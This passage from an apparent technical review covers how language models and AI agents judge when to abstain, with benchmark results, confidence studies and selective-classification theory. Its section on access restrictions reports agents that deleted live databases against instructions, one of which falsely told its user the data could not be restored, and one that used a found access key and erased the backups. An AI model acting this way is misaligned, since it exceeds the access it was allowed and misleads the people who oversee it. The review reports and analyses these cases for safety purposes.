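If a model can already detect that information is missing, it may need very little training to act on that gap. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained models on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth.

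The method uses two copies of a model, one with no instruction and one with a two-sentence instruction to answer questions that the given information can settle and decline the rest. In each of ten training steps, the copy without the instruction writes 32 solutions to the payphone problem. Training then moves its next-token probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy. The researchers supply no correct answer and don't label the problem as unanswerable.

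The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 744 new questions.

| | Original model | With the instruction | Trained on 1,120 problems | Trained on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 47% | 75% | 77% | 86% |
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 91% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Answerable questions declined | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 3.2% |

Li and Gu attribute the single problem's advantage partly to the solvable problems in the larger set, which contribute little to the training because the two copies already behave alike on them.

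The missing information was essential to the training's effect. When the researchers added the initial rate to the payphone problem and repeated the training, the model declined only 46% of unanswerable questions. Five short training problems without any maths raised the figure to 77% on average, but two complicated puzzles produced almost no improvement. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse after training on the payphone problem than with the instruction.

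Before training, when Qwen3-4B pointed out a gap in its reasoning, it still answered more than two out of five times. Training reduced this rate almost tenfold, evidently because the model learned to act on gaps it was already noticing.

The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. The unanswerable science questions came from AbstentionBench and were made by deleting the background information, so the model had learned to notice that something was missing from the question. This wouldn't help it with a complete question that it gets wrong, so the result doesn't show that it had learned the limits of its scientific knowledge. Other training can address problems that are complete but too hard. For example, the training in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced a model's errors on a maths competition from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems.

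More than half of the 744 test questions were unanswerable, which makes the trade-off look better than it might in ordinary use. If only 20 of 1,000 questions lacked necessary information, training on the payphone problem would make Qwen3-4B correctly decline about eight more of them but answer about 34 fewer of the others correctly. That would be worthwhile only if an invented answer did more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably true for drug doses.

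### Invented and rare concepts

A question can also be unanswerable because it concerns something that doesn't exist. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", the disease "hemophilia lymphoma" and the event "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models about them. They counted every response as a hallucination unless the model abstained.

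Six widely used open models hallucinated about twice as often when asked what a concept meant, which implies that it exists, as when asked directly whether it existed (33.4% versus 16.2% of cases). A system could reduce these errors by checking whether a concept exists before trying to explain it, though many would remain.

Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. The full study covered 23 models. Small general models often abstained more reliably than larger models, reasoning models and models specialized in medicine or law. Specialized training may make a model more likely to interpret an unfamiliar medical term, because its training data contained so many real ones.

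Jung and Gonen found that models which often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline questions about real ones. Frequently declining questions about invented concepts therefore doesn't prove that a model can tell them from real ones. Some of the apparent success may come from general caution, which causes over-refusal.

The researchers propose using invented concepts to study how models handle rare ones. Invented concepts are convenient because a program can generate thousands of names, whereas reliable questions about rare subjects are hard to collect. But a model should decline to describe an invented disease, while for a rare disease it should give whatever reliable information it has. A developer who trained a model only on invented names might teach it to decline questions about rare subjects as well.

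The scoring is also strict when an invented term has an understandable meaning. One example is "levamisole dermatitis", since levamisole is a real drug. A model that explained the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug would count as hallucinating, although a doctor might find the explanation reasonable. Models could also give the same explanation every time, and then checking whether their answers are consistent would not show that the term was invented.

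### Whether confidence depends on the model or the question

A model's confidence may reflect cues in the question instead of knowledge of itself. Most models would struggle with a question about an obscure village, for example, so a program could predict failure from the village's name without examining the model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that many apparent demonstrations of self-knowledge have this problem. They set two conditions for introspection. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning its report depends on internal states that an observer could not infer from the input alone. Second, it must represent something about those states, such as that it is guessing, and not merely use them to produce an answer.

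In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the words of each sentence did as well as the model. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the more common group.

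Another experiment tested whether models could detect a direct change to their internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often could, but they also reported such a change when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some subject. The models may have detected that something was unusual without knowing where it came from.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models are incapable of it. *Looking Inward* (2024) is more favourable, reporting that models can access facts about their own behaviour that their training data don't reveal, though this ability didn't extend well to related tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also finds privileged access in leading models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such experiments and describes the results as mixed.

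In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's internal state, and others read the internal state of a different model given the same question. On complete test sets, the probes that read the other model usually predicted about as well.

One reason is that models succeed and fail on many of the same questions. Any two of the three main models in the study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own state gave an advantage of about 5% on facts and none on maths.

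Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small effect with two models trained on different text. Each model's average P(IK) was 46% to 48% on trivia that only it could answer and 41% on trivia that only the other could answer. Most of the score evidently reflected how hard the question was for both models.

Safe abstention requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and it matters little whether that score counts as introspection. Cues in the question can help. Paragraph length was one of the most useful inputs to the error predictor that Kamath and colleagues built. Without it, the share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 52%.

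But an estimator that relies on such cues can fail when their relationship to accuracy changes. If long paragraphs were hard in the training data but easy in a new source, the estimator would cause the model to decline too many questions. It could also become outdated after an update that adds new facts to the model, because the questions would look the same as before. And if two questions look equally difficult, it can't distinguish the one the model can answer from the one it can't.

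Confidence based mainly on topic works much like capability exclusion. An estimator trained on data in which a model fails most ophthalmology questions may give all such questions low scores, including those the model would get right. Although the developer didn't choose this restriction, it needs revising when the model improves, just as a written rule would.

If a model has little privileged access to its own mistakes, other models can help find them. Suppose two equally accurate models answer 100 factual questions, and on 20 of them only one model is right. Each model is right on ten of those 20 and wrong on the other ten. A system that uses the first model's answers but declines whenever the two models differ would withhold ten right answers and at least ten wrong ones, including some that the first model would have repeated every time it was asked. It would withhold more wrong answers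 if the models sometimes gave different wrong answers to the same question, but it would still give any wrong answer the models shared.

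## AI agents judging whether they can do a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. An agent that gives up after 30 steps may already have rewritten half the files in a project or emailed a customer, whereas a chatbot that declines a question changes nothing.

Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time gets through 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. Some failures come from things that have little to do with what the model knows, such as an expired password, a missing software package or a website with a new layout. But an agent can collect evidence while it works, for example by running a program's tests to see whether a fix worked.

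The formula for driverless taxis, p > (L − D)/(1 + L), shows why the timing of a refusal matters. Suppose a successful change to a database does 1 unit of good and a botched one does 9 units of harm. Stopping before the work starts does no harm, so the agent should go ahead only if its chance of success is above 90%. Halfway through, the data may be in two incompatible formats. If stopping then does 4 units of harm, the threshold falls to 50%. An agent with a 60% chance of success should therefore refuse the job at the start, but finish it if it discovers the difficulty halfway. If a backup can restore the database in a minute, stopping halfway does almost no harm.

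### Accepting work when failure is costly

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and warned them that failing later would be a very serious mistake. Every model predicted it would solve more tasks than it did, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above the ones they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

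To see how these estimates affect decisions, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The prompt included earlier contracts and their results, along with an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

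On average, half the contracts were for tasks that every model had already solved, and half were for tasks that every model had already failed. Accepting all nine contracts or declining all nine would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn $4.50. Leaving out tasks of medium difficulty should have made the choice easier than in ordinary work.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made about zero profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting roughly half of those offered, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Even so, at the end every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

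Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling feasible contracts from impossible ones. Suppose a model earns $1 for each contract it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. If it accepts 100 contracts and completes 50, its profit is zero. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about and completes 32 of them, it earns $32 − $18 = $14, even though its ability to rank contracts by feasibility is the same.

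Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Nearly all the decisions fitted a consistent confidence threshold, and every model weighed losses more heavily than gains. By Chow's rule, a threshold of 0.8 would mean that losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one.

This also explains how a small loss of confidence could change so many decisions. A model with a threshold of 80% accepts every task if it estimates its chance of success at 85% on each, and declines every task if those estimates drop to 75%. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring one's own work from controlling it. In those terms, the contract experiment found a fault mainly in monitoring.

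In the first two experiments, the researchers turned off the models' reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. A third experiment used longer tasks and included models that reason. Ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix 499 problems in real software projects, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

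The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. The final estimate was significantly better than the first at ranking successes above failures for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved the ranking, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. A developer deciding which Sonnet runs to stop would have done better with an early estimate than a later one. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

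Barkan and colleagues point out that better estimates would also have a drawback, because an agent carrying out a cyberattack would be more dangerous if it could avoid actions likely to fail and reveal it.

### Judging unfinished and finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used harder programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One agent tried to solve each of 100 problems, which required changes to about four files on average. Other agents running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success.

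The first judge saw only the task and the existing code. Others read the record of the work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. After the work was finished, one judge reviewed the patch (the proposed change to the code), and another reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimates, some calculated from the published gaps between predicted and actual success.

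| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

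All but one of these averages are too high. The drop in confidence during the work was also a poor guide to which attempts would fail. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 on attempts that failed, so a rule that stopped a run after a large drop would have been more likely to stop a successful attempt than a failing one. Gemini was a partial exception, because by the halfway point its confidence ranked successes above failures 64% of the time, up from chance level.

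In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Each model judged its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record and look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Seeing a finished patch made the judges more confident again. In a task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the judge gave a 45% chance of success before the work, because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of an option. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked successes above failures slightly better than estimates from ordinary reviews did, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

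Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the share of failing patches rated at least 70% likely to be right from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad patches, which a developer could have achieved more cheaply by recalibrating the scores. With the other two models, it lowered confidence more for bad patches, but the sample was again too small to be sure.

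Comparing different models was less useful here than it can be for factual questions. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The judges could read files but not run code, so that they would not see test results. This also kept them from gathering the best evidence about whether a patch worked. A reviewer who could run tests might be much less overconfident, though the agents in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment could run code and were still too optimistic.

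### Training a model to hand over problems

Both studies obtained their estimates through prompting alone. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) instead trained six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to decide before attempting a problem whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model.

The researchers had each model attempt every training problem five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then compared several kinds of fine-tuning against reinforcement learning, which gave +1 for a decision that matched this record and −1 for one that didn't.

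Training a model to judge its ability can change that ability. After fine-tuning on the decisions alone, the models kept an average of only 34% of their original maths performance and 20% of their science performance. A model damaged this way might predict its failures well simply because it fails so often, so Yang and colleagues retested every model's ability after training. Reinforcement learning left the models' ability practically unchanged.

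It also usually produced better decisions. With Qwen3-4B, 87.8% of the maths decisions were right, compared with 79.0% after fine-tuning on explanations written by a stronger model. The fine-tuned version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, so its confidence looked almost perfectly calibrated overall. But it often chose the wrong problems, and its decisions were right less often than if it had chosen to solve every problem, which would have been right 81.8% of the time.

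Yax and colleagues found that confidence trained on factual questions tracked accuracy mainly near the training data. The ability to judge when to delegate transferred at least partly to new problems. On a new set of maths problems, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest rather than delegate them. Before training, Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B chose to solve all 722 problems in a programming set. After training on maths or science, they delegated 8% to 17% of these problems, although a single attempt succeeded on only 57% to 68%.

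The models' choices still correlated with their own success rates, at 0.22 to 0.32, after the researchers controlled for each programming problem's general difficulty, measured by how often an unrelated model solved it.

A small model that delegates well can save money. Qwen3-1.7B answered 60% of maths problems correctly by itself and 73% when it could pass some to a model with 235 billion weights. Passing on the same number of problems at random gave 65%, and using the large model for all of them gave 86%. Delegation decisions can also help developers choose training data. When researchers used them to select 5% to 20% of a pool of medical questions for further training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a medical test rose from 42% to between 56% and 57%. Training on the whole pool raised it only to 48%.

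The definition of "solvable" was generous for maths. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. That standard works when somebody can check several answers and keep the right one, but not when an agent gets one attempt at changing a live database. The training also covered single problems, not tasks that take dozens of steps.

### Outdated self-descriptions

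Recent models can also underestimate themselves. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), posted on December 5, describes what Variengien calls quick experiments with the latest Claude and OpenAI models. He left out the system prompt that tells a model its name in an ordinary chat. The models knew their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or tier within that family.

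He also asked them to estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models, gave similar estimates. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of the index.

Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date, rather than from measuring what they could do.

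He suspects that models learn what they are like mainly from text about older models. Pretraining text predates the model, so any AI systems it describes are predecessors. Later training on millions of difficult tasks adjusts the model's weights to make it better at them, but doesn't necessarily leave a record of how many it solved. When asked about its abilities, the model can draw on years of articles about weaker systems but very little about itself.

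This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Developers may have trained the models to sound modest. A model may also lack a basis for predicting its score on an index when its training data include no system as capable as itself.

A model can underestimate itself in general and still be overconfident about a particular task. For example, a model that can complete 60 of 100 tasks might guess that it can complete 40, then give each task an 80% chance when it sees them one at a time. The two judgements can rest on different evidence. The model may base its general estimate on what it has read about AI, but it judges a specific bug by how the bug looks. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, the judge gave a 72% chance of success because the issue was clear and the solution seemed to follow existing patterns in the code, but the attempt failed.

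Hong tested six models on real work at Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models tended to prefer their own output to better human work.

Models can also both underestimate and overestimate their knowledge within one subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy and stock prices. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it got 61% right among the facts it said it didn't know. But models could also claim to know facts dated up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

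An agent that underestimates its general ability could refuse tasks it can do, and if it overestimates its chances on a particular task, it starts work that it will fail. Telling a model that it is more capable than it thinks could correct the first error but worsen the second, by raising task estimates that are already too high. A record of its results on similar tasks would be more useful, although only some models in the contract experiment made good use of one. Those models and the ones that Kaddour and colleagues tested are at least about a year old, and newer models may judge individual tasks differently.

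### Taking away access after a destructive error

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company whose software builds apps from written instructions, deleted a live database belonging to software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make any changes. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change the user's code. The separation was a capability exclusion because it kept an agent working on development away from live data, however confident the agent was.

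The Russian news site SecurityLab reports that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only part of the data. Self-assessment might not have prevented this kind of error, because an agent can correctly judge that it knows how to reset a database and still be wrong about which database it is resetting. If the agent's account had been unable to delete live data, its mistake would have produced an error message.

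Permissions also help where a mistake would do so much harm that the agent should be almost certain before it acts. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded only 22% of the time, so a high estimate from it would not justify that certainty.

But a permission works only if it covers every route to the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that in April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, erased a company's database in nine seconds. According to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent found an access key in the code of the startup PocketOS, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too. Telling an agent to avoid live data does little if the files it reads contain a working key. The company would have to remove such keys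 or limit what they allow, and keep backups in an account the agent can't reach.

Nine seconds is also too short for a person to notice the mistake and intervene, so approval has to come before the command runs, and that takes time. Suppose an agent runs 200 database commands a day, and one in 10,000 would destroy live data. On average, the agent would destroy live data every 50 days. If self-assessment stops 80% of the destructive commands, this would happen every 250 days. Removing the agent's write access would prevent all of these losses, as long as the people who take over the work make no such mistakes.

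If ten of the daily commands must change live data, and a person needs three minutes for each, the restriction takes up half an hour of staff time a day. That amounts to 125 hours for each additional disaster the company avoids compared with relying on self-assessment. This is worthwhile for a company that could lose months of customer records, but not for a hobby project with a backup from the night before.

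The restriction blocks some of the most valuable work an agent could do. The agent can't correct a customer's wrong address, update the structure of a live database for a new version of an app, or repair corrupted records while everyone is asleep. With read-only access, it could still diagnose problems that appear only in the live system, but it could also see private data. It can also rehearse changes on a copy and prepare the exact command for a person to approve. However, copies of large files can be expensive, and any copy soon becomes outdated if the original keeps changing.

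## What can be guaranteed when the data change

A developer can set a confidence threshold that mathematically guarantees a low selective risk. The standard guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Since 2020, computer scientists have proved other guarantees that still hold when the data change, but a system may have to decline far more cases to meet them, sometimes nearly all.

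### A guarantee for familiar cases

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) starts with a trained classifier and a confidence score. The developer chooses a maximum selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee will turn out false. The method then sets the confidence threshold using labelled examples held out from training.

A low error rate on these cases isn't enough, because a small sample can look good by luck. Suppose that at some threshold the system answers m held-out cases and gets k of them wrong. The method calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving

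Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes if the true error rate were b. At any higher rate, such a good result would be even less likely.

For example, a developer with 1,000 held-out photographs wants a selective risk of at most 5%. The developer tries three thresholds and allows each bound a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 3%.

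| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 16 | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The best choice is 0.8, which gives 60% coverage. At 0.7 the observed error rate is below the target, but the true rate could plausibly be above it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their classifier got about 6.5% wrong when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, it answered 79% of a separate set of test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. The method doesn't require calibrated confidence. If the score ranks answers badly, the guarantee still holds but coverage falls.

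Conformal abstention applies a similar idea to language models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), the model rates how similar its repeated answers to a question are, much as in semantic entropy, and a statistical procedure sets the threshold for declining so that the hallucination rate stays below a chosen limit. The limit held on several sets of factual questions. If the rate counts declined questions in the total, however, the rate among answered questions can exceed the limit. For example, five hallucinations per 100 questions at 50% coverage is a selective risk of 10%.

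The calibration questions must come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) states this condition explicitly, and Geifman and El-Yaniv also assume it. VALID's certificate holds for every possible prompt, but it limits off-topic answers, not wrong ones.

A change in the mix of cases alone can break the guarantee. Suppose 100 of the 600 photographs the system answered in the example were dark, and it got ten of these and six of the 500 bright ones wrong. Its error rate is 10% on dark photographs and 1.2% on bright ones. If half of the photographs it answers in winter are dark, its selective risk rises to 5.6%, above the target, even though it is no worse at either kind.

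### Declining where plausible rules disagree

Users often supply new cases long before anyone labels them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use such unlabelled cases to decide where a classifier should decline. They call their framework PQ learning, after the distribution P that supplies the labelled training examples and the distribution Q that supplies the new ones. The learner must keep two quantities small:

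- the share of cases from P that it declines
- the share of cases from Q that it answers wrongly

The limit applies to refusals on the old cases (P) rather than the new ones (Q) because, if the two have nothing in common, the only safe response may be to decline every new case. The limit on P still rules out a system that always declines, and it also limits refusals on Q when the change is small. The share declined on Q is at most the share declined on P plus the total variation distance, which is the fraction of cases one would have to replace to turn P into Q. If the system declines 1% of old cases and the new data differ in 30% of cases, it declines at most 31% of the new ones.

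A one-dimensional example shows how the method works. Suppose software has to imitate an inspector who passes metal parts whose lengths fall between two limits the software doesn't know. In the training examples, the inspector passed parts of 12, 15 and 18 millimetres and failed parts of 5 and 27. The lower limit must be between 5 and 12, and the upper limit between 18 and 27. Under every rule that fits the examples, a part of 14 millimetres passes and a part of 30 fails, but a part between 5 and 12 or between 18 and 27 passes under some of these rules and fails under others.

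A new supplier then sends 1,000 parts, 300 of which fall in the gaps. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, would proceed as follows:

1. It chooses a rule that fits all the training examples, such as passing parts from 12 to 18 millimetres.
2. It looks for a rival rule that also fits them but disagrees with the chosen rule about as many new parts as possible. Here the rival passes everything from just above 5 to just below 27 millimetres.
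3. It declines every part on which the two rules disagree, which leaves 700 parts.
4. It repeats the search on the remaining parts and stops when no rival disagrees about more than a small share ε of the new parts.

The inspector's real rule also fits the training examples, so it is always among the possible rivals. So when the search stops, the chosen rule can be wrong about at most a share ε of the new parts. The algorithm never declines a training example, so it should rarely decline similar parts later. If only four of the 1,000 parts had been in the gaps and ε were 1%, the algorithm would have answered all 1,000 and made at most four mistakes.

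The unlabelled parts are essential. If the inspector had failed every part in the training data, the passing range could lie in any gap between their lengths, so software that declined wherever plausible rules disagree would decline almost every length. With the unlabelled parts, it can decline only in the gaps that contain many of them and predict "fail" everywhere else.

This also protects against an attack that defeats ordinary confidence scores. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters, found one image of each letter that the classifier misread, and added 3,000 almost identical copies of it to the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing abstaining network, judged each image separately and misclassified the copies. A simplified version of the new method learned to tell training images from test images and declined to classify those that were clearly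 new. It made few errors while declining few ordinary letters, and it also worked when the researchers added capital letters instead of the copies. The proof does not cover this simplified version.

### What the theorem requires

With n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron declines at most a share ε* of cases from P and answers at most 2ε* of cases from Q wrongly, where

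ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the permitted rules can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the rules are. For the inspector's intervals, d is 2 because, given three points, an interval can't include the outer two without the middle one.

Even for such a simple rule, a strong guarantee requires a lot of data. With 10,000 examples of each kind and a δ of 5%, the theorem guarantees only that the system will decline at most 13% of old cases and answer at most 26% of new ones wrongly. With a million of each, the limits fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. If d were a million, ε* would not drop below 100% until n reached nearly 160 million. In practice a system may do much better than these limits, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of rules no method can avoid the square root. For those classes, halving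 the combined rate of errors and refusals takes about four times as many examples, compared with roughly twice as many when the data do not change.

The limit on wrong answers is again a percentage of all new cases, so a system that answers only 10% of them can meet a 2% limit with a selective risk of 20%.

P and Q can be any distributions, but the same rule must give the right answers in both. Suppose the new parts go to a customer with tighter limits, so a 17-millimetre part should now fail. The software still passes it, because its length is familiar and every plausible rule passes it. The software can't detect this kind of change from unlabelled data. A chatbot has the same problem when a hospital changes its recommended dose of a drug but patients keep asking about the drug in the same words.

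The correct rule must also be among those the learner considers. If the best available rule is wrong in up to 2% of cases, no method can guarantee that errors on the new data and refusals on the old will both be below 5%. This is a serious obstacle for language models, because they rarely fit all their training data perfectly and the open-ended questions they answer may have several good answers. The theorem covers yes-or-no rules, so it doesn't apply directly to a chatbot.

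Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using PQ learning to make up for unrepresentative training data. Their example is software that classifies people's gender from photographs and makes more mistakes on dark-skinned faces. Declining those photographs would avoid mistakes but deny the service mainly to one group. They recommend collecting more diverse photographs instead, or in some cases not using machine learning.

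### Rejecting a whole dataset

A system can also accept or reject a new dataset as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduced a framework of the same name, in which a learner that accepts the dataset must supply a classifier with a low error rate on it. If the new data have the same distribution as the training data, the learner must accept with high probability.

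One method compares statistics of the old and new data, such as averages, variances and correlations, and rejects the new dataset if they differ too much. Another counts the new cases on which plausible rules disagree. If the rules disagree on 300 of the 1,000 metal parts, this second method would reject the whole delivery, including the 700 parts the system could judge correctly.

This resembles capability exclusion, except that a test on the new data triggers the refusal, so the developer doesn't have to predict which group of cases will cause trouble.

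The definition obliges the learner to accept only if nothing has changed, so a learner that rejects after a tiny, harmless change still satisfies it. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) say in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that earlier algorithms often did this. Their own versions accept moderate changes. The paper also gives the first efficient PQ learning algorithms for several simple classes of rules. Both results assume that the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve.

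In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, without assumptions about the training data, deciding whether to reject a whole dataset is not fundamentally easier than judging each case. They show how to turn any efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects whole datasets into one that judges individual cases.

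If the original algorithm accepts the new data, the conversion uses the algorithm's classifier for every case. If the algorithm rejects the new data, it has detected some difference between the old and new data, which gives a weak clue to whether a single case is old or new. The conversion uses such clues to divide the cases into regions and runs the algorithm again within each. It answers in regions where the algorithm accepts and declines in regions that contain almost only new cases. In regions with hardly any new cases, it can give any answer, because few mistakes are possible there.

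Computer scientists already had strong evidence that PQ learning takes impractically long for halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted measurements and answer yes if the total is high enough. The proof means that this evidence also applies to rejecting whole datasets. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoided the problem for halfspaces by letting the learner choose examples and ask for their correct labels before it sees the new data. A developer with access to an expert could sometimes do this, but their proof covers only these simple rules.

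### Stopping an agent when its surroundings change

An early mistake can lead an agent into situations it has never seen. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to agents that imitate an expert. The agent has records of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the situations the expert encountered in the new environment. For example, a company might have steering data from its own cars in one city but only dashcam video from another.

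The agent must rarely stop in the training environment. In the new environment, it must do nearly as well as the expert up to the point where it stops. Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, compares the agent's policy with a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit the training records. When the policies are deterministic, the agent continues while its policy and all the validators would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

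Applying PQ learning separately at every step would require an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of steps, a factor of 2,500 for a 50-step task. SeqRejectron avoids this growth by checking the whole sequence of actions up to each point. A randomly chosen set of at most ten validators can keep the expected share of runs that stop too late at 10%, however long the task is. The data required can still grow with the penalty for a failed run and the number of possible policies.

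The researchers tested an approximate version on simulated control tasks and Atari games, with 30 expert demonstrations for each. When the agent stopped, the expert took over. An agent that never stops performs worse than the expert, and the table shows how much of that gap the handovers closed.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Runs stopped in training environment | Gap closed in new environment |
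|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor strength cut to 40% | 1.6% | 51% |

Part of this success is due to the expert. An agent that handed over at the first step of every run in the new environment would close the whole gap without doing any work, and the theorem doesn't limit how often the agent stops there. The theorem also assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty. That is not always true, since taxis have stalled while waiting for remote staff.

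In every task except Pendulum, a simpler rule that stopped the agent when enough policies disagreed did about as well. The choice of policies mattered more. In the walker task, copies of the agent's policy closed 16% of the gap because they tended to agree with the agent even in unfamiliar situations. Validators trained to disagree with the agent in the new environment closed 51%.

When the walker was shoved once at the start of its run, stopping didn't help because the situations that followed looked familiar. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over control late was worse than letting the agent continue.

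### Certified abstention for language models

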